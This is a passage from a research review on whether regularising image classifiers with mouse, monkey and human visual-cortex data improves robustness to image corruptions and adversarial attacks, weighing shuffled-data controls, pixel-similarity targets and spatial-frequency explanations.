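The bigger limitation is that the attack takes only a single step. Such an attack works badly if the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away, and a network's gradients can become misleading in this way without the network becoming robust. Projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, would often still succeed. Pirlot and colleagues report no multi-step or black-box attack, so their experiment shows that networks trained with real V1 data resisted a weak attack better than those trained with shuffled data, which is less than Li and colleagues showed with mice.

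### Common corruptions

In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to label images and, at the same time, predict V1 responses through a readout. This is a looser constraint than matching similarities. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) reports that the classifier was a VGG-19 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and that it became more robust to 9 of 14 common corruptions. Robustness rose steadily with the amount of neural data used.

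Pirlot and colleagues add that the 2021 experiment did not noticeably improve accuracy and did not test adversarial images. Neither summary gives a result for shuffled responses. The steady rise with more data is some evidence that the recordings matter, but a surrogate could in principle show the same trend.

Jain and colleagues tested robustness to image corruptions using recordings from three visual areas and a shuffled control. Their V1 data came from two macaques and covered 166 neurons and 7,250 image-response pairs. The other data covered 88 recording sites in V4 and 168 in IT, with 3,200 images. They matched each area to the corresponding stage of CORnet-Z while training it on CIFAR-100, then measured accuracy on 19 corruptions at five levels of severity. They trained ten networks for each condition and gave the networks being compared the same starting weights and image order so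 that they could use paired tests.

With deep CCA, matching V1 alone, V4 alone or all three areas together gave no significant improvement over the unregularised network on any corruption. Matching IT alone helped with pixelation and JPEG compression. Several other apparent gains were no longer significant after Jain and colleagues corrected for testing 19 corruptions at once. The V1 result contrasts with the improvement on nine corruptions in the 2021 experiment, though that experiment used a larger classifier, different images and a different loss.

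Under deep CCA, shuffling the recordings greatly reduced robustness to every corruption. Averaged over the 19 corruptions, robustness was higher with the real data than with the shuffled data (*p* = 0.0003). But the real data did no better than no neural data, so the shuffled target most likely caused the difference by harming robustness. Without the comparison to no neural data, the result would have looked like strong evidence that neural data helps.

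Shuffling may have been so much more harmful here than in the accuracy tests by Pirlot and colleagues because of the amount of data. A weighted sum of 166 unrelated numbers can reproduce only about 2% of the variance of a pattern over 7,250 images. The figures are about 3% and 5% for the V4 and IT recordings, compared with 84% in the earlier experiment. The small networks can do better than a weighted sum, but fitting the shuffled responses would be much harder without changes to the classifier. Training would then push the classifier's own layers, including the IT stage just before its output, more strongly toward producing a pattern unrelated to the images. Jain and colleagues did not test this explanation.

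They also tried two losses that other researchers had developed for learning from unlabelled images. In both, small networks first convert the classifier's activations and the recordings into short codes. InfoNCE trains the classifier's code for an image to be more similar to the code for the brain's response to that image than to the codes for other images in the batch. VICReg combines three aims:

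$$L=2\,s(Z,Z')+2\,\big[v(Z)+v(Z')\big]+\big[c(Z)+c(Z')\big]$$

Here *Z* holds the codes from the classifier and *Z′* the codes from the brain. The term *s* is the squared distance between the two codes for the same image. The term *v* penalises any element of a code that varies too little across images, and *c* penalises elements that are correlated with each other. Shuffling the recordings breaks the pairing in *s*, but *v* and *c* still push the codes to be varied and non-redundant, which can benefit a shuffled control too.

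VICReg with all three areas improved robustness to contrast, saturation, fog and frost corruptions compared with using no neural data. The real data also beat the shuffled data on the average over all 19 corruptions (*p* = 0.01) and on 9 of the 19 individually, where chance would give about one at the threshold used. Those nine included contrast, fog and frost, so on these three the real data beat both the shuffled data and no neural data.

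InfoNCE gave a significant gain only for contrast, although the abstract reports gains for two corruptions. Shuffling did not change this gain, so there is no reason to attribute it to the monkeys' responses.

These results are modest. The final networks labelled only about 45% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, and even the best loss gave no reliable gain on 15 of the 19 corruptions. The three successes are still better controlled than most evidence in this area. They also show that the choice of loss can affect whether real data outperform shuffled data, even when the recordings, classifier and test are the same.

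### Monkey IT and adversarial attacks

If the robustness of primate vision develops along the ventral stream, recordings from IT should be more useful than recordings from V1. For *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023), Dapello, Kar and colleagues used implanted electrode arrays to record from IT in six macaques. They then fine-tuned a classifier to make its late stage resemble IT while keeping its accuracy on object recognition. According to Jain and colleagues, the classifier was CORnet-S, a much deeper relative of CORnet-Z already trained on ImageNet, and the similarity measure was CKA.

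The researchers varied the training conditions to produce networks that resembled IT to different degrees. They scored each network's similarity to IT in animals whose recordings they had not used for training, so a network could not score well merely by matching the particular neurons in its training data. They also scored similarity on two image sets with different statistics. None of the V1 experiments by Federer, Pirlot or Jain and their colleagues tested similarity in new animals.

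Dapello and colleagues found a strong correlation between similarity to IT and agreement with human behaviour. The behavioural measure depends on which individual images people get wrong, so a network can improve on it without becoming more accurate. Networks more similar to IT were also more robust to adversarial images.

The strength of the regulariser is an obvious confounder in this correlation. Giving the neural loss more weight should make a network more similar to IT, but it also strengthens the regulariser, which might increase robustness whatever its target. Dapello and colleagues used the right controls for this, training also on image-shuffled IT responses and on random Gaussian responses. Their abstract gives no margin over these controls, so the correlation alone is weaker evidence that similarity to IT improves robustness than it first appears.

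The improvements in behaviour and robustness carried over to images with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the IT training set. A general smoothing effect should have protected those categories too, so this is some evidence against the idea that any regulariser would produce the same gains. But fine-tuning also showed the network extra images of the trained categories, and that alone might have made it more robust on them. Training on the same images with shuffled IT responses would test this, because it changes only which response is paired with each image.

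Jain and colleagues offer reasons why IT data helped in the 2023 work but did little in their own experiment. CORnet-S has much richer features than CORnet-Z, and the monkeys in the 2023 work saw artificially generated pictures of single objects from ten categories, which may have evoked more consistent responses. *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision*, a master's thesis by Djambazovska (2023), likewise reports that a network aligned with macaque IT became more robust to image perturbations and adversarial attacks, and that the network's similarity to IT extended to new animals. The thesis abstract mentions no shuffled control.

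### Human brain scans

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, compared seven areas of the human brain as sources of a training signal. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of high-resolution fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. Their main results come from one person, chosen for the quality of the recordings, but they found a similar pattern in three others.

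They first trained a response model for each brain area, as Li and colleagues had done for mice. Each model was an 18-layer ResNet that predicted the area's fMRI response to a photograph, trained on 8,859 images and tested on another 982. The models could then predict the brain response to any picture, including ones nobody had seen in the scanner.

A second ResNet18 learned to sort ImageNet pictures into 50 categories and to reproduce the predicted responses to the same pictures. If *z* is the network's activity after its last convolutional block, the loss for one picture is

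$$L=\ell\big(f^{t}(z),y\big)+\alpha\,\big\lVert f^{n}(z)-g(x)\big\rVert^{2}$$

Here *f*ᵗ is the layer that produces the category scores, *ℓ* is the classification loss and *y* is the correct label. The layer *f*ⁿ is trained to reproduce *g*(*x*), the response model's prediction for picture *x*, and α sets the weight of this task. Both layers take the same activity *z* as input, so learning to predict brain responses can change the features available for classification.

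Shao and colleagues attacked the networks with projected gradient descent under the L-infinity norm. All seven neural targets made the network more robust than the controls, and later areas generally helped more. The gains were similar for V1 and V2, larger for V4, larger still for the later areas LO, VO and PHC, and largest for TO, a temporal-occipital area. This order held under four other attacks, including some that used the L2 norm. It also held on CIFAR-100, where the gains were smaller, and when the researchers used the networks' features to caption photographs.

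The order of the areas has other possible explanations. TO had the best fMRI signal and the most accurate response model, and Shao and colleagues suggest that it may have given the best results because its training target was the least noisy. TO is also sensitive to motion, and researchers seldom study it as an area for recognising still objects, although it has been linked to the perception of three-dimensional shape.

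The design of the network could also favour later areas. Shao and colleagues attached every target, including V1, to the end of the network. Federer and colleagues had found that V1 data reduced accuracy when they matched it to a late stage. V1 might have done better at an early layer, so later areas might have had an advantage partly because they fit a late layer better.

The network with the highest robustness score may not make the fewest errors under attack, because Shao and colleagues divide each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. A network that labels 80% of clean images and 40% of attacked ones correctly would score 0.5. Another that labels 60% and 33% correctly would score 0.55, although it gets fewer attacked images right. The score is useful for comparing what share of their accuracy networks lose under attack.

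Their shuffled controls, for V1 and TO, were no more robust than an ordinary network. This result looks cleaner than the one in the monkey experiments, but it depends on how they shuffled. They paired each training picture with the predicted response to another picture chosen at random. If the partner changes each time the picture comes round, as their description suggests, the network can do no better than predict the average response over all pictures. Similarly, a shuffled similarity matrix that a network has not memorised pushes every similarity towards the average. The layer *f*ⁿ can predict the average response with its constant terms alone, without using the picture. Once it does, the neural loss barely affects the rest of the network, and the control becomes an ordinary classifier.

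The shuffles used by Federer et al. and Pirlot et al. gave each image the same wrong response throughout training, so the targets could keep influencing the network. This may be why shuffled data helped in those experiments but not with fMRI. The fMRI control shows that noisy guidance alone doesn't help, but not whether a consistent but meaningless target would also make the network more robust.

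Shao and colleagues ran a second control that addresses part of this. They took the target from an untrained response model with random weights. Such a target is consistent and depends on the picture, but contains no information from the brain. It also gave no benefit, which suggests that the response model's design is not enough to explain the gains. This is close to the control that would be most informative for the mouse experiment. The main uncertainty is how much the untrained model's output varies between pictures. If it varies little, constant terms could again satisfy most of the loss.

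Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, describe the same control differently, as guidance by randomly generated, unstructured noise. If that description is right, the control is a much weaker test. They still infer from the controls that the gains come from "information uniquely encoded in ventral stream representations". The word "uniquely" is too strong even under the more favourable description, because neither control used a trained artificial network as the teacher, as Li and colleagues did with VGG. The experiments therefore cannot show that another source of information about objects would have worked less well.

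Another comparison makes a general smoothing effect less likely. Shao and colleagues (2024) trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that makes a network's output change more gradually with its input. They attacked these and the brain-guided networks with adversarial images made for an ordinary classifier. At similar levels of smoothness, the brain-guided networks resisted the images better than the weight-decay networks. Gradient masking cannot explain this result, because the attack used another network's gradients. But such attacks work best on networks that resemble the one they were made for, and Shao and colleagues found that the brain-guided networks had unusually different representations, so some of the resistance may come from this difference rather than from being harder to fool in general.

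### Real recordings against surrogates

The table separates accuracy on clean images from robustness. "Real" means the correctly paired recordings, and "none" means a network with no neural regulariser.

| Study | Area | Surrogate | Accuracy on clean images | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mouse V1 | Shuffled matrix, VGG layer | Real slightly below none | Real beat both surrogates on noise and adversarial images |
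| Federer and colleagues | Monkey V1 | Each neuron shuffled, Gaussian | Real about equal to shuffled, both above none | Wrong training labels only: random targets with V1 statistics also beat none |
| Pirlot and colleagues | Monkey V1 | Shuffled, Gaussian | Shuffled within 0.4 points of real | Real beat shuffled on moderate single-step attacks; order changed on strong ones |
| Safarani and colleagues | Monkey V1 | No result in later summaries | No noticeable gain | Improved on 9 of 14 corruptions |
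| Jain and colleagues, deep CCA | Monkey V1, V4 and IT | Shuffled | About 45% | Real beat shuffled but not none |
| Jain and colleagues, VICReg | Monkey V1, V4 and IT | Shuffled | About 45% | Real beat both shuffled and none on at least 3 of 19 corruptions |
| Jain and colleagues, InfoNCE | Monkey V1, V4 and IT | Shuffled | About 45% | Real equal to shuffled; one gain over none |
| Dapello and colleagues | Monkey IT | Shuffled, Gaussian | Preserved | Rose with similarity to IT; abstract gives no margin over surrogates |
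| Shao and colleagues (2024) | Human V1 to TO | Mismatched pictures, untrained response model | Used only to scale the robustness scores | Real beat both surrogates and none; TO gained most |

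## Pixel similarity and low spatial frequencies as an explanation

Networks trained on real recordings were often more robust than networks trained on shuffled recordings, so the brain's responses to particular images probably matter. But a training target computed from pixels might work just as well, because V1 neurons respond to simple patterns of light and dark, and photographs with similar pixels tend to evoke similar V1 responses.

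### A target without recordings

Attias and colleagues tested this in *A Brain-Inspired Regularizer for Adversarial Robustness*, first posted in 2024 and later revised and retitled *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*. Both versions include the main comparisons, and the revision adds a test with the SimBA attack.

They fitted new response models to the 2019 mouse recordings and averaged the models' similarities to get the target for the classifier. They also computed a similarity directly from each pair of photographs, by writing each photograph as a list of pixel values, subtracting the mean and taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists. These pixel similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with the target, so about 69% of the target's variance could be predicted from the photographs without any mouse recordings. The correlation between modelled and measured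 similarities in 2019 was lower, at 0.73, but noise in the recordings reduces that figure, so the target isn't necessarily closer to pixel similarity than to similarity in the mouse's responses.

Attias and colleagues then repeated the mouse experiment with the same classifier and image collections, but used pixel similarities as the target. The network became modestly more robust to Gaussian noise and to the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions. It became more robust to uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, only at high noise levels. It did not become more robust to transferred attacks, which are made with the gradients of an unregularised network, whereas the neural target had helped against these too.

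When the researchers plotted the two similarity matrices side by side, the same pattern appeared in both but stood out more in the neural one. They therefore exaggerated the pixel similarities with a threshold, *Th*:

$$S^{Th}_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij}>Th\\ -1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij}<-Th\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the CIFAR experiments, *Th* was 0.8. The actual targets were just below 1 and just above −1, because the loss applies arctanh, which is infinite at 1 and −1.

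For example, two four-pixel images might have the values (0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, −0.2, −0.3) after subtracting the mean. Their dot product is 0.22 and their lengths are 0.447 and 0.510, so their cosine is 0.96. This exceeds 0.8, so the target is 1. If the network's own similarity for the pair is also 0.96 and the experimenters use 0.999 in place of 1, the loss is about 3.2, which pushes the network to respond even more similarly to the two images. A third image, (0.1, 0.3, −0.3, −0.1), has a cosine of 0.6 with the first. This pair's target is 0, although the two images have something in common.

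In Attias and colleagues' interpretation, the target treats very similar photographs as adversarial versions of each other. The analogy is loose because these photographs differ far more than an original and its adversarial version. Two images whose pixel vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 63% of that length apart. If the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image have a typical spread of 0.25, shifting every pixel by 0.0034, the median for the 2019 mouse network, moves the image by about 1.4% of its length. The network therefore has to ignore much larger differences than an attacker would use, though not necessarily differences of the same kind.

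The thresholded pixel target worked about as well as the neural one against Gaussian noise, transferred attacks and the Boundary Attack. These results are averages over seven training runs for the pixel target and five for the neural one. The pixel target also worked on colour images and when the photographs came from CIFAR-10 itself. Using 1,000 or even 100 photographs instead of the usual 5,000 still gave a meaningful gain.

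The comparison may slightly favour the pixel target. Attias and colleagues chose its threshold and regularisation weight by requiring at least 90% of the unregularised network's accuracy on clean images and higher accuracy than that network on distorted ones, and they checked this with some of the same attacks they used to report results. The neural target had the same weight, α = 10, but no threshold to adjust. However, they tried few settings, so a better pixel target may exist.

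The pixel experiments used only black-box attacks, which is a more serious limitation. The 2019 experiment also used white-box attacks, and the pixel experiments don't show that the two targets would do equally well against those. Neither target helped against SimBA, and the pixel target was less effective against some common corruptions. Adversarially trained networks remained more robust than the pixel-regularised ones. Attias and colleagues accept this because they wanted to find out what made the neural regulariser work, not to build the strongest defence.

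### Whether V1 recordings add anything

If a target computed from pixels works about as well as one computed from mouse V1, the gain does not require the recordings. The shuffled and VGG controls in the 2019 experiment could not have shown this, because neither tested the simplest alternative, that the mouse data were an indirect measure of which photographs look alike.

V1 data may still contain other useful information. About 31% of the variance in the modelled similarities is not shared with the pixels, and the response models may have missed more. Raw pixel similarities also worked less well than neural ones. Attias and colleagues closed the gap with a threshold, which they thought of by looking at the neural matrix. The recordings were therefore useful in developing the method, even if the finished version doesn't need them.

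It is also unclear whether the exaggeration comes from the mouse or from the response model, which might sharpen pixel similarities regardless of the responses it learned. Computing similarities from an untrained response model would help settle this. Training a classifier on only the part of the neural similarities that pixel similarity doesn't predict could show whether V1 adds anything useful beyond the pixels.

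Pixel targets are even less informative about inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Two photographs of a chair from different angles may have very different pixels, but IT responses still carry the object's identity. A pixel target would push the network to give the two photographs unrelated responses, while an IT target would probably push it to give them similar ones. The gains from monkey IT and from later areas of the human brain therefore need a separate explanation.

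### Spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of gratings, which are patterns of evenly spaced light and dark bars. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of times its pattern repeats across the image, in cycles per image. Low frequencies give the broad layout of light and dark, and high frequencies give edges, texture and other fine detail. Blurring mainly removes the high frequencies. Each cycle needs at least two pixels, so a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image can hold up to 16 cycles from side to side, and a 224-pixel-wide image can hold up to 112. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 4 to 8 cycles per image.

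Pixel similarity depends mostly on low spatial frequencies. Photographs have very roughly the same total power (squared contrast) in every octave, but each octave contains about four times as many separate gratings as the one below it, counting all orientations. Chance agreements between two images average out more over more gratings, so each octave contributes only about half as much variation to pixel similarity as the octave below it.

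Two photographs with a pixel similarity above 0.8 usually share a broad layout and differ in detail, so a network that responds similarly to both has to ignore some of the detail. Consistent with this, Attias and colleagues found that their pixel-regularised networks did best against high-frequency corruptions. The smallest perturbations that fooled these networks also had relatively more low-frequency content than those that fooled the unregularised network, which suggests that fine patterns had become less effective at fooling them.

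### Low frequencies in robust networks

In 2023, Li and colleagues proposed that neural regularisers work partly by making networks rely on low frequencies. When they split the mouse similarity matrix into components, a few accounted for most of its structure, and these responded to broad patterns in the photographs.

They then examined the mouse-regularised ResNet18 and a VGG19 trained with monkey V1 responses using Safarani and colleagues' method. Both gained most on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, the three high-frequency corruptions.

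Li and colleagues also measured which frequencies fool each network. For each of 1,000 images, they found the smallest perturbation that fooled the network and calculated its half-power frequency, below which half of its power lies. An attacker limited to small perturbations will concentrate on the frequencies that affect the network most, so the perturbation's spectrum gives some indication of what the network is sensitive to.

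A more direct test used hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. If the low frequencies come from a dog and the high frequencies from a truck, the network's answer shows which frequencies it relies on. As the cut-off between the two pictures rises, the dog supplies more of the image, until the network is as likely to answer "dog" as "truck". Li and colleagues call this cut-off the reversal frequency. A low value means the network needs only the broadest shapes to answer "dog" more often than "truck".

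| | Mouse V1: without | Mouse V1: with | Monkey V1: without | Monkey V1: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget at which half the attacks succeed | 1.25/255 | 2.89/255 | 1.84/255 | 2.46/255 |
| Half-power frequency (fraction of sampling frequency) | 0.442 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.306 |
| Reversal frequency (fraction of the highest frequency) | 0.528 | 0.371 | 0.426 | 0.376 |

Mouse regularisation lowered the reversal frequency from about 8.4 to 5.9 cycles per image. With a cut-off of 7 cycles, the ordinary network would usually name the picture that supplied the detail, and the mouse-regularised network the one that supplied the broad shapes.

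The monkey data fit the explanation less well. The budget needed to fool the network rose by 34%, but the half-power frequency fell by only 3%, compared with 29% for the mouse network. The two experiments used different classifiers, images and losses, so their numbers needn't match exactly. Still, such a small shift probably doesn't explain the whole gain in robustness, and Li and colleagues suspect that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency.

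The difference between the species may come partly from their eyesight and partly from the size of the images they were shown. Neurons in mouse V1 prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree of visual angle, and those in monkey V1 about 2.43. The images were about 67.5 degrees high for the mice and 6.7 degrees for the monkeys, so the preferred frequencies were about 2.7 and 16.3 cycles per image, respectively. Showing the monkeys larger images would have increased this gap. The mouse target may therefore have helped because mice see the world as rather blurred, and not because they have solved the problem of robust vision.

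### Blurring the image instead

Li and colleagues looked for the same preference in 15 other CIFAR-10 networks: six ordinary ones, seven trained for adversarial robustness and two trained for robustness to corruptions. All the robust networks had lower half-power frequencies than the ordinary ones, and networks that took larger perturbations to fool tended to have lower half-power frequencies. But this could happen even if low frequencies were not the cause, because any defence that protects mainly against fine patterns will leave an attacker with coarser ones.

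To change the frequencies directly, they placed a fixed blur in front of a ResNet18. A Gaussian blur of width σ pixels multiplies a grating of *f* cycles per pixel by

$$H(f)=e^{-2\pi^{2}\sigma^{2}f^{2}}$$

Li and colleagues used a Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 pixels. In a 32-pixel image, this leaves 84% of a grating's contrast at 2 cycles per image, 50% at 4 cycles and only 6% at 8 cycles. An attacker who uses 8 cycles must make the pattern about 16 times stronger for it to reach the classifier at its original strength. The classifier could learn to sharpen the image, which would undo some of the protection, but Li and colleagues report that blurring improved robustness to adversarial perturbations and common corruptions. Gradients can pass through the blur, so the attacks could take it into account. A second fixed filter, which kept only the 512 largest principal components of the images,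 served the same purpose.

This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the experimenters imposed the preference for low frequencies themselves. It shows that this preference can make a network more robust, but not how much of the neural regulariser's gain comes from it. Measuring that share would require a regularised network with its frequency preference held fixed.

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy on corrupted images rose and then fell as the blur widened. On ImageNet, the two adversarially trained networks had a stronger low-frequency preference than the ordinary network but did worse on corrupted images, which Li and colleagues attribute to these networks' low accuracy on clean images. The other ImageNet networks also departed further from the pattern set by the blurred ones, so a simple division into low and high frequencies seems to explain less for larger images.

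### The narrow band that people use

People don't rely mainly on the lowest frequencies. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues had 14 people and 76 networks sort low-contrast grayscale photographs into 16 categories. They added noise to one octave of spatial frequency at a time and measured how much it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in an octave is enough, the person or network must depend on that octave.

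Human accuracy was most sensitive to noise between about 28 and 56 cycles per image, a band one octave wide. Earlier experiments had found a similarly narrow band for recognising letters. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise at frequencies that hardly affected people could still lower the networks' accuracy.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower bands might be more robust, but their own results are mixed. Adversarial training widened the networks' bands, and among adversarially trained networks, those with wider bands tended to be more robust. The mouse experiment can't test the suggestion because CIFAR-10 images are too small to contain frequencies as high as 28 cycles.

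Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether alignment with human cortex works by making networks prefer low spatial frequencies or the human frequency band. Their conference abstract, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, reports that networks guided by later visual areas relied more on both, but that imposing these preferences on a network did not improve its robustness.

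Shao and colleagues qualify the conclusion in the full paper. They measured the spectra of successful perturbations for the controls and the networks guided by seven areas of the human brain. Across ten networks compared with an unguided one, the share of power in the human band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 for those between 56 and 112 cycles.

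Robustness increased along the visual pathway, so anything else that increased along it would correlate with robustness too. The strong numbers for the human band therefore don't establish that it explains robustness. To test this, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to prefer chosen frequencies. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that had the phase, or position, of the gratings scrambled outside a chosen band. This keeps the contrast at each frequency but destroys the shapes there, so only the chosen band still shows the object. They trained five ResNet18s per condition on 50 ImageNet categories and attacked them with projected gradient descent at seven budgets.

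| Band left intact | Adversarial robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human band (28–56 cycles) | Lower, and lower still with more scrambled images |
| Low frequencies, in three versions | About equal or slightly higher |
| Human band in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |

The perturbation spectra confirmed that the training had shifted each network towards its intended band. A preference for the human band therefore does not explain the gains from brain data, despite the correlation of 0.98.

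A preference for low frequencies may explain a little of the gain in robustness. The networks trained to have this preference shifted toward low frequencies much more than the brain-guided networks did, but they gained less robustness. If the shift were the main cause, they should have gained more. The abstract's firmer rejection of this explanation probably reflects its different methods, which were filtering the images and adding noise to chosen frequency bands. Filtered images produced no advantage in the full paper either.

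Shao and colleagues also scrambled one frequency band at a time, leaving the rest intact. Robustness fell when they scrambled the human band, but fell more when they scrambled frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Low frequencies therefore seem to matter more than the human band for keeping a network robust, even though emphasising them adds little.

Differences in method make these results easier to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues kept their blur in place during the attack, so it directly weakened fine perturbations. Shao and colleagues changed only the training images, so their networks still received every frequency at test time and could use fine detail, which remained informative in at least half the training images. They acknowledge that a built-in filter might work better, but note that it would also change the gradients that white-box attacks use. The brain data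 also differed, so a low-frequency preference could explain much of the gain from mouse V1 on tiny grayscale images but little of the gain from late human areas on larger colour images.

Shao and colleagues also compared the frequency-trained networks with fMRI responses from V1, V4 and TO, the temporal-occipital area that had produced the largest gain in robustness. Most of the networks were no more similar to the brain than an ordinary network. One low-frequency version was somewhat more similar to V1 and V4, but much less similar than the networks trained on those areas. They suggest that the brain data instead help by making the responses to each category more compact and easier to separate from other categories, and that changes in frequency preference are a by-product.

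### How quickly the variance falls off

Another candidate explanation is the spectrum of the cortical responses, in which the *n*th principal component has a variance roughly proportional to 1/*n*. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) builds on a 2019 experiment by Stringer and colleagues, who recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 while showing the animals large sets of images, including 2,800 from ImageNet. With natural images, component 100 had about one-tenth the variance of component 10.

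Stringer and colleagues argued that this keeps the code detailed without making it unstable. If the variance falls off too slowly, the fine components carry so much of the response that a tiny change in the image can alter it abruptly. For images that vary in *d* independent ways, they proved that a smooth code requires a decay faster than

$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-(1+2/d)}$$

where λ*ₙ* is the variance of the *n*th component. The exponent approaches 1 when *d* is large.

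Nassar and colleagues penalised digit classifiers for departing from 1/*n* after the tenth component. This made a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units more robust to single-step attacks and 40-step projected gradient descent, without training on any adversarial images. They describe the results as nowhere near the best defences, and each is an average over only three training runs. In deeper networks, forcing an intermediate layer to have equal variance in every component made the network brittle, and imposing 1/*n* on the last hidden layer did not restore robustness in a fully connected network.

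The exponent found in mice may not be the best one for networks. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022) searched over exponents and found that dense networks were more accurate and more robust with values of about 2 to 3, a much steeper decay than the brain's. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* likewise found a slightly faster decay in two robust networks than in their non-robust counterparts. The robust networks' preferred spatial frequencies were also closer to those of macaque V1.

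The pixel similarity account overlaps with the spatial frequency account. If the power of a grating in a photograph falls with the square of its frequency, and the number of gratings below a given frequency rises with the square of that frequency, then the variance of the *n*th pixel component falls as about 1/*n*. A pixel similarity matrix would therefore have roughly the same decay that Stringer and colleagues found in mouse cortex. However, they also found power-law decay with images that had different statistics, so the decay in the cortex is not simply a copy of the decay in the image.

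The thresholded pixel target worked about as well as the neural target, but it may not have a 1/*n* spectrum. If few pairs of photographs exceed the threshold, the target is close to zero except where an image is compared with itself, and its variance is spread almost evenly over the components. A target therefore does not seem to need a 1/*n* spectrum to help. The network may still have developed one, because it did not have to match the target exactly.

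The decay also doesn't easily explain why recordings from some visual areas help more than others. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports power-law decay in several regions of the human brain, over nearly four orders of magnitude of components. If the exponents are similar, a network trained on V1 and one trained on TO would acquire much the same decay, but training on TO improved robustness more.

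## Whether more brain-like networks are more robust

Researchers can study the link between neural similarity and robustness without training new networks. They score existing networks on neural similarity and on accuracy under attack, then check whether the two scores rise together. This takes little enough computation to cover a hundred networks or more, but networks with different scores usually differ in many other ways too.

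### A simulated V1 at the front of a network

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) scored 30 convolutional networks on how much of the variance in primate V1 responses each could explain. They reported that networks that explained more of the variance were also more accurate under white-box attacks.

They then built networks called VOneNets. The first stage of a VOneNet, the VOneBlock, simulates V1, and its weights stay fixed during training. An ordinary convolutional network takes the VOneBlock's output and learns to classify from it.

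The block starts with Gabor filters, which are small patches of grating that fade out towards the edges:

$$G(u,v)=\exp\left(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2}-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f u+\varphi)$$

Here *u* is the position across the bars, *v* is the position along them, and *f* is the spatial frequency. φ shifts the bars sideways, and the two σ values set the size of the patch. The mix of orientations and frequencies follows published measurements of V1 neurons.

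A simulated simple cell takes one filter's output and sets negative values to zero. In the classical model, a complex cell takes two filters whose bars are a quarter of a cycle apart, squares their outputs, adds the squares and takes the square root. If a grating produces outputs of 3 and 4, the complex cell's response is 5. If the grating shifts sideways so that the outputs become 5 and 0, the response is still 5, so it doesn't depend on exactly where the grating's bars are.

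The block's last step adds random noise like that of real neurons. In a Poisson model, the variance of a spike count equals its mean, so a count that averages 4 spikes typically varies by 2, and one that averages 100 varies by 10.

Dapello and colleagues tested VOneNets on a combined benchmark of white-box attacks and common corruptions. They report that VOneNets outperformed the standard networks they were built from by 18% and the best existing defences by 3%, while staying accurate on clean ImageNet images. All parts of the block contributed to the improvement. The NeurIPS meta-review describes the gain on image distortions as marginal, so most of the improvement seems to be in resistance to attacks.

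This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the front end themselves. But the block changes several things at once. Its noise alone could make a network harder to attack, because the attacker's gradients differ on every pass. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) makes a stronger claim in its title, for networks with V1-like front ends. Even if that claim is right, matching V1 isn't necessary for robustness in general, because adversarial training improves robustness without a simulated V1.

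VOneNets were more robust only to small perturbations, and adversarially trained networks beat them on larger ones. The size of the gain on small perturbations is also uncertain. Hoak, Li and McDaniel later tried a stronger set of attacks on seven VOneNets, but could not run them because the networks altered or masked their gradients. They suggest that the earlier results may have overestimated robustness. The failure to run the attacks doesn't show that the networks are weak, and Dapello and colleagues had added further white-box controls to a revised version of their paper.

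### A survey of 118 networks

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) looked for a relationship between similarity and robustness in a much larger and more varied set of models, 118 ImageNet classifiers from the Brain-Score platform. They used the platform's 106 benchmarks to measure similarity.

Hoak and colleagues attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent, one searches for the nearest misclassified image, and one is a black-box attack. The L-infinity budgets were 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, lower than is typical on leaderboards such as RobustBench. They chose small budgets so that accuracy would vary between networks instead of falling to zero for most of them.

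The benchmarks fall into three groups. Neural benchmarks compare a network with recordings from V1, V2, V4 or IT. Behavioural benchmarks compare the network's answers with people's. Engineering benchmarks measure accuracy on ordinary, distorted or unusual pictures, so they don't measure similarity to a brain.

Hoak and colleagues averaged each network's scores within each group. Among the 118 networks, the neural average explained at most 13% of the variance in accuracy under attack, the behavioural average 7.1% and the engineering average 27%. Hoak and colleagues later expanded the study to 144 networks and 105 benchmarks, and the relationships became weaker:

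| Average score | Variance explained at 0.25/255 | At 0.5/255 | At 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
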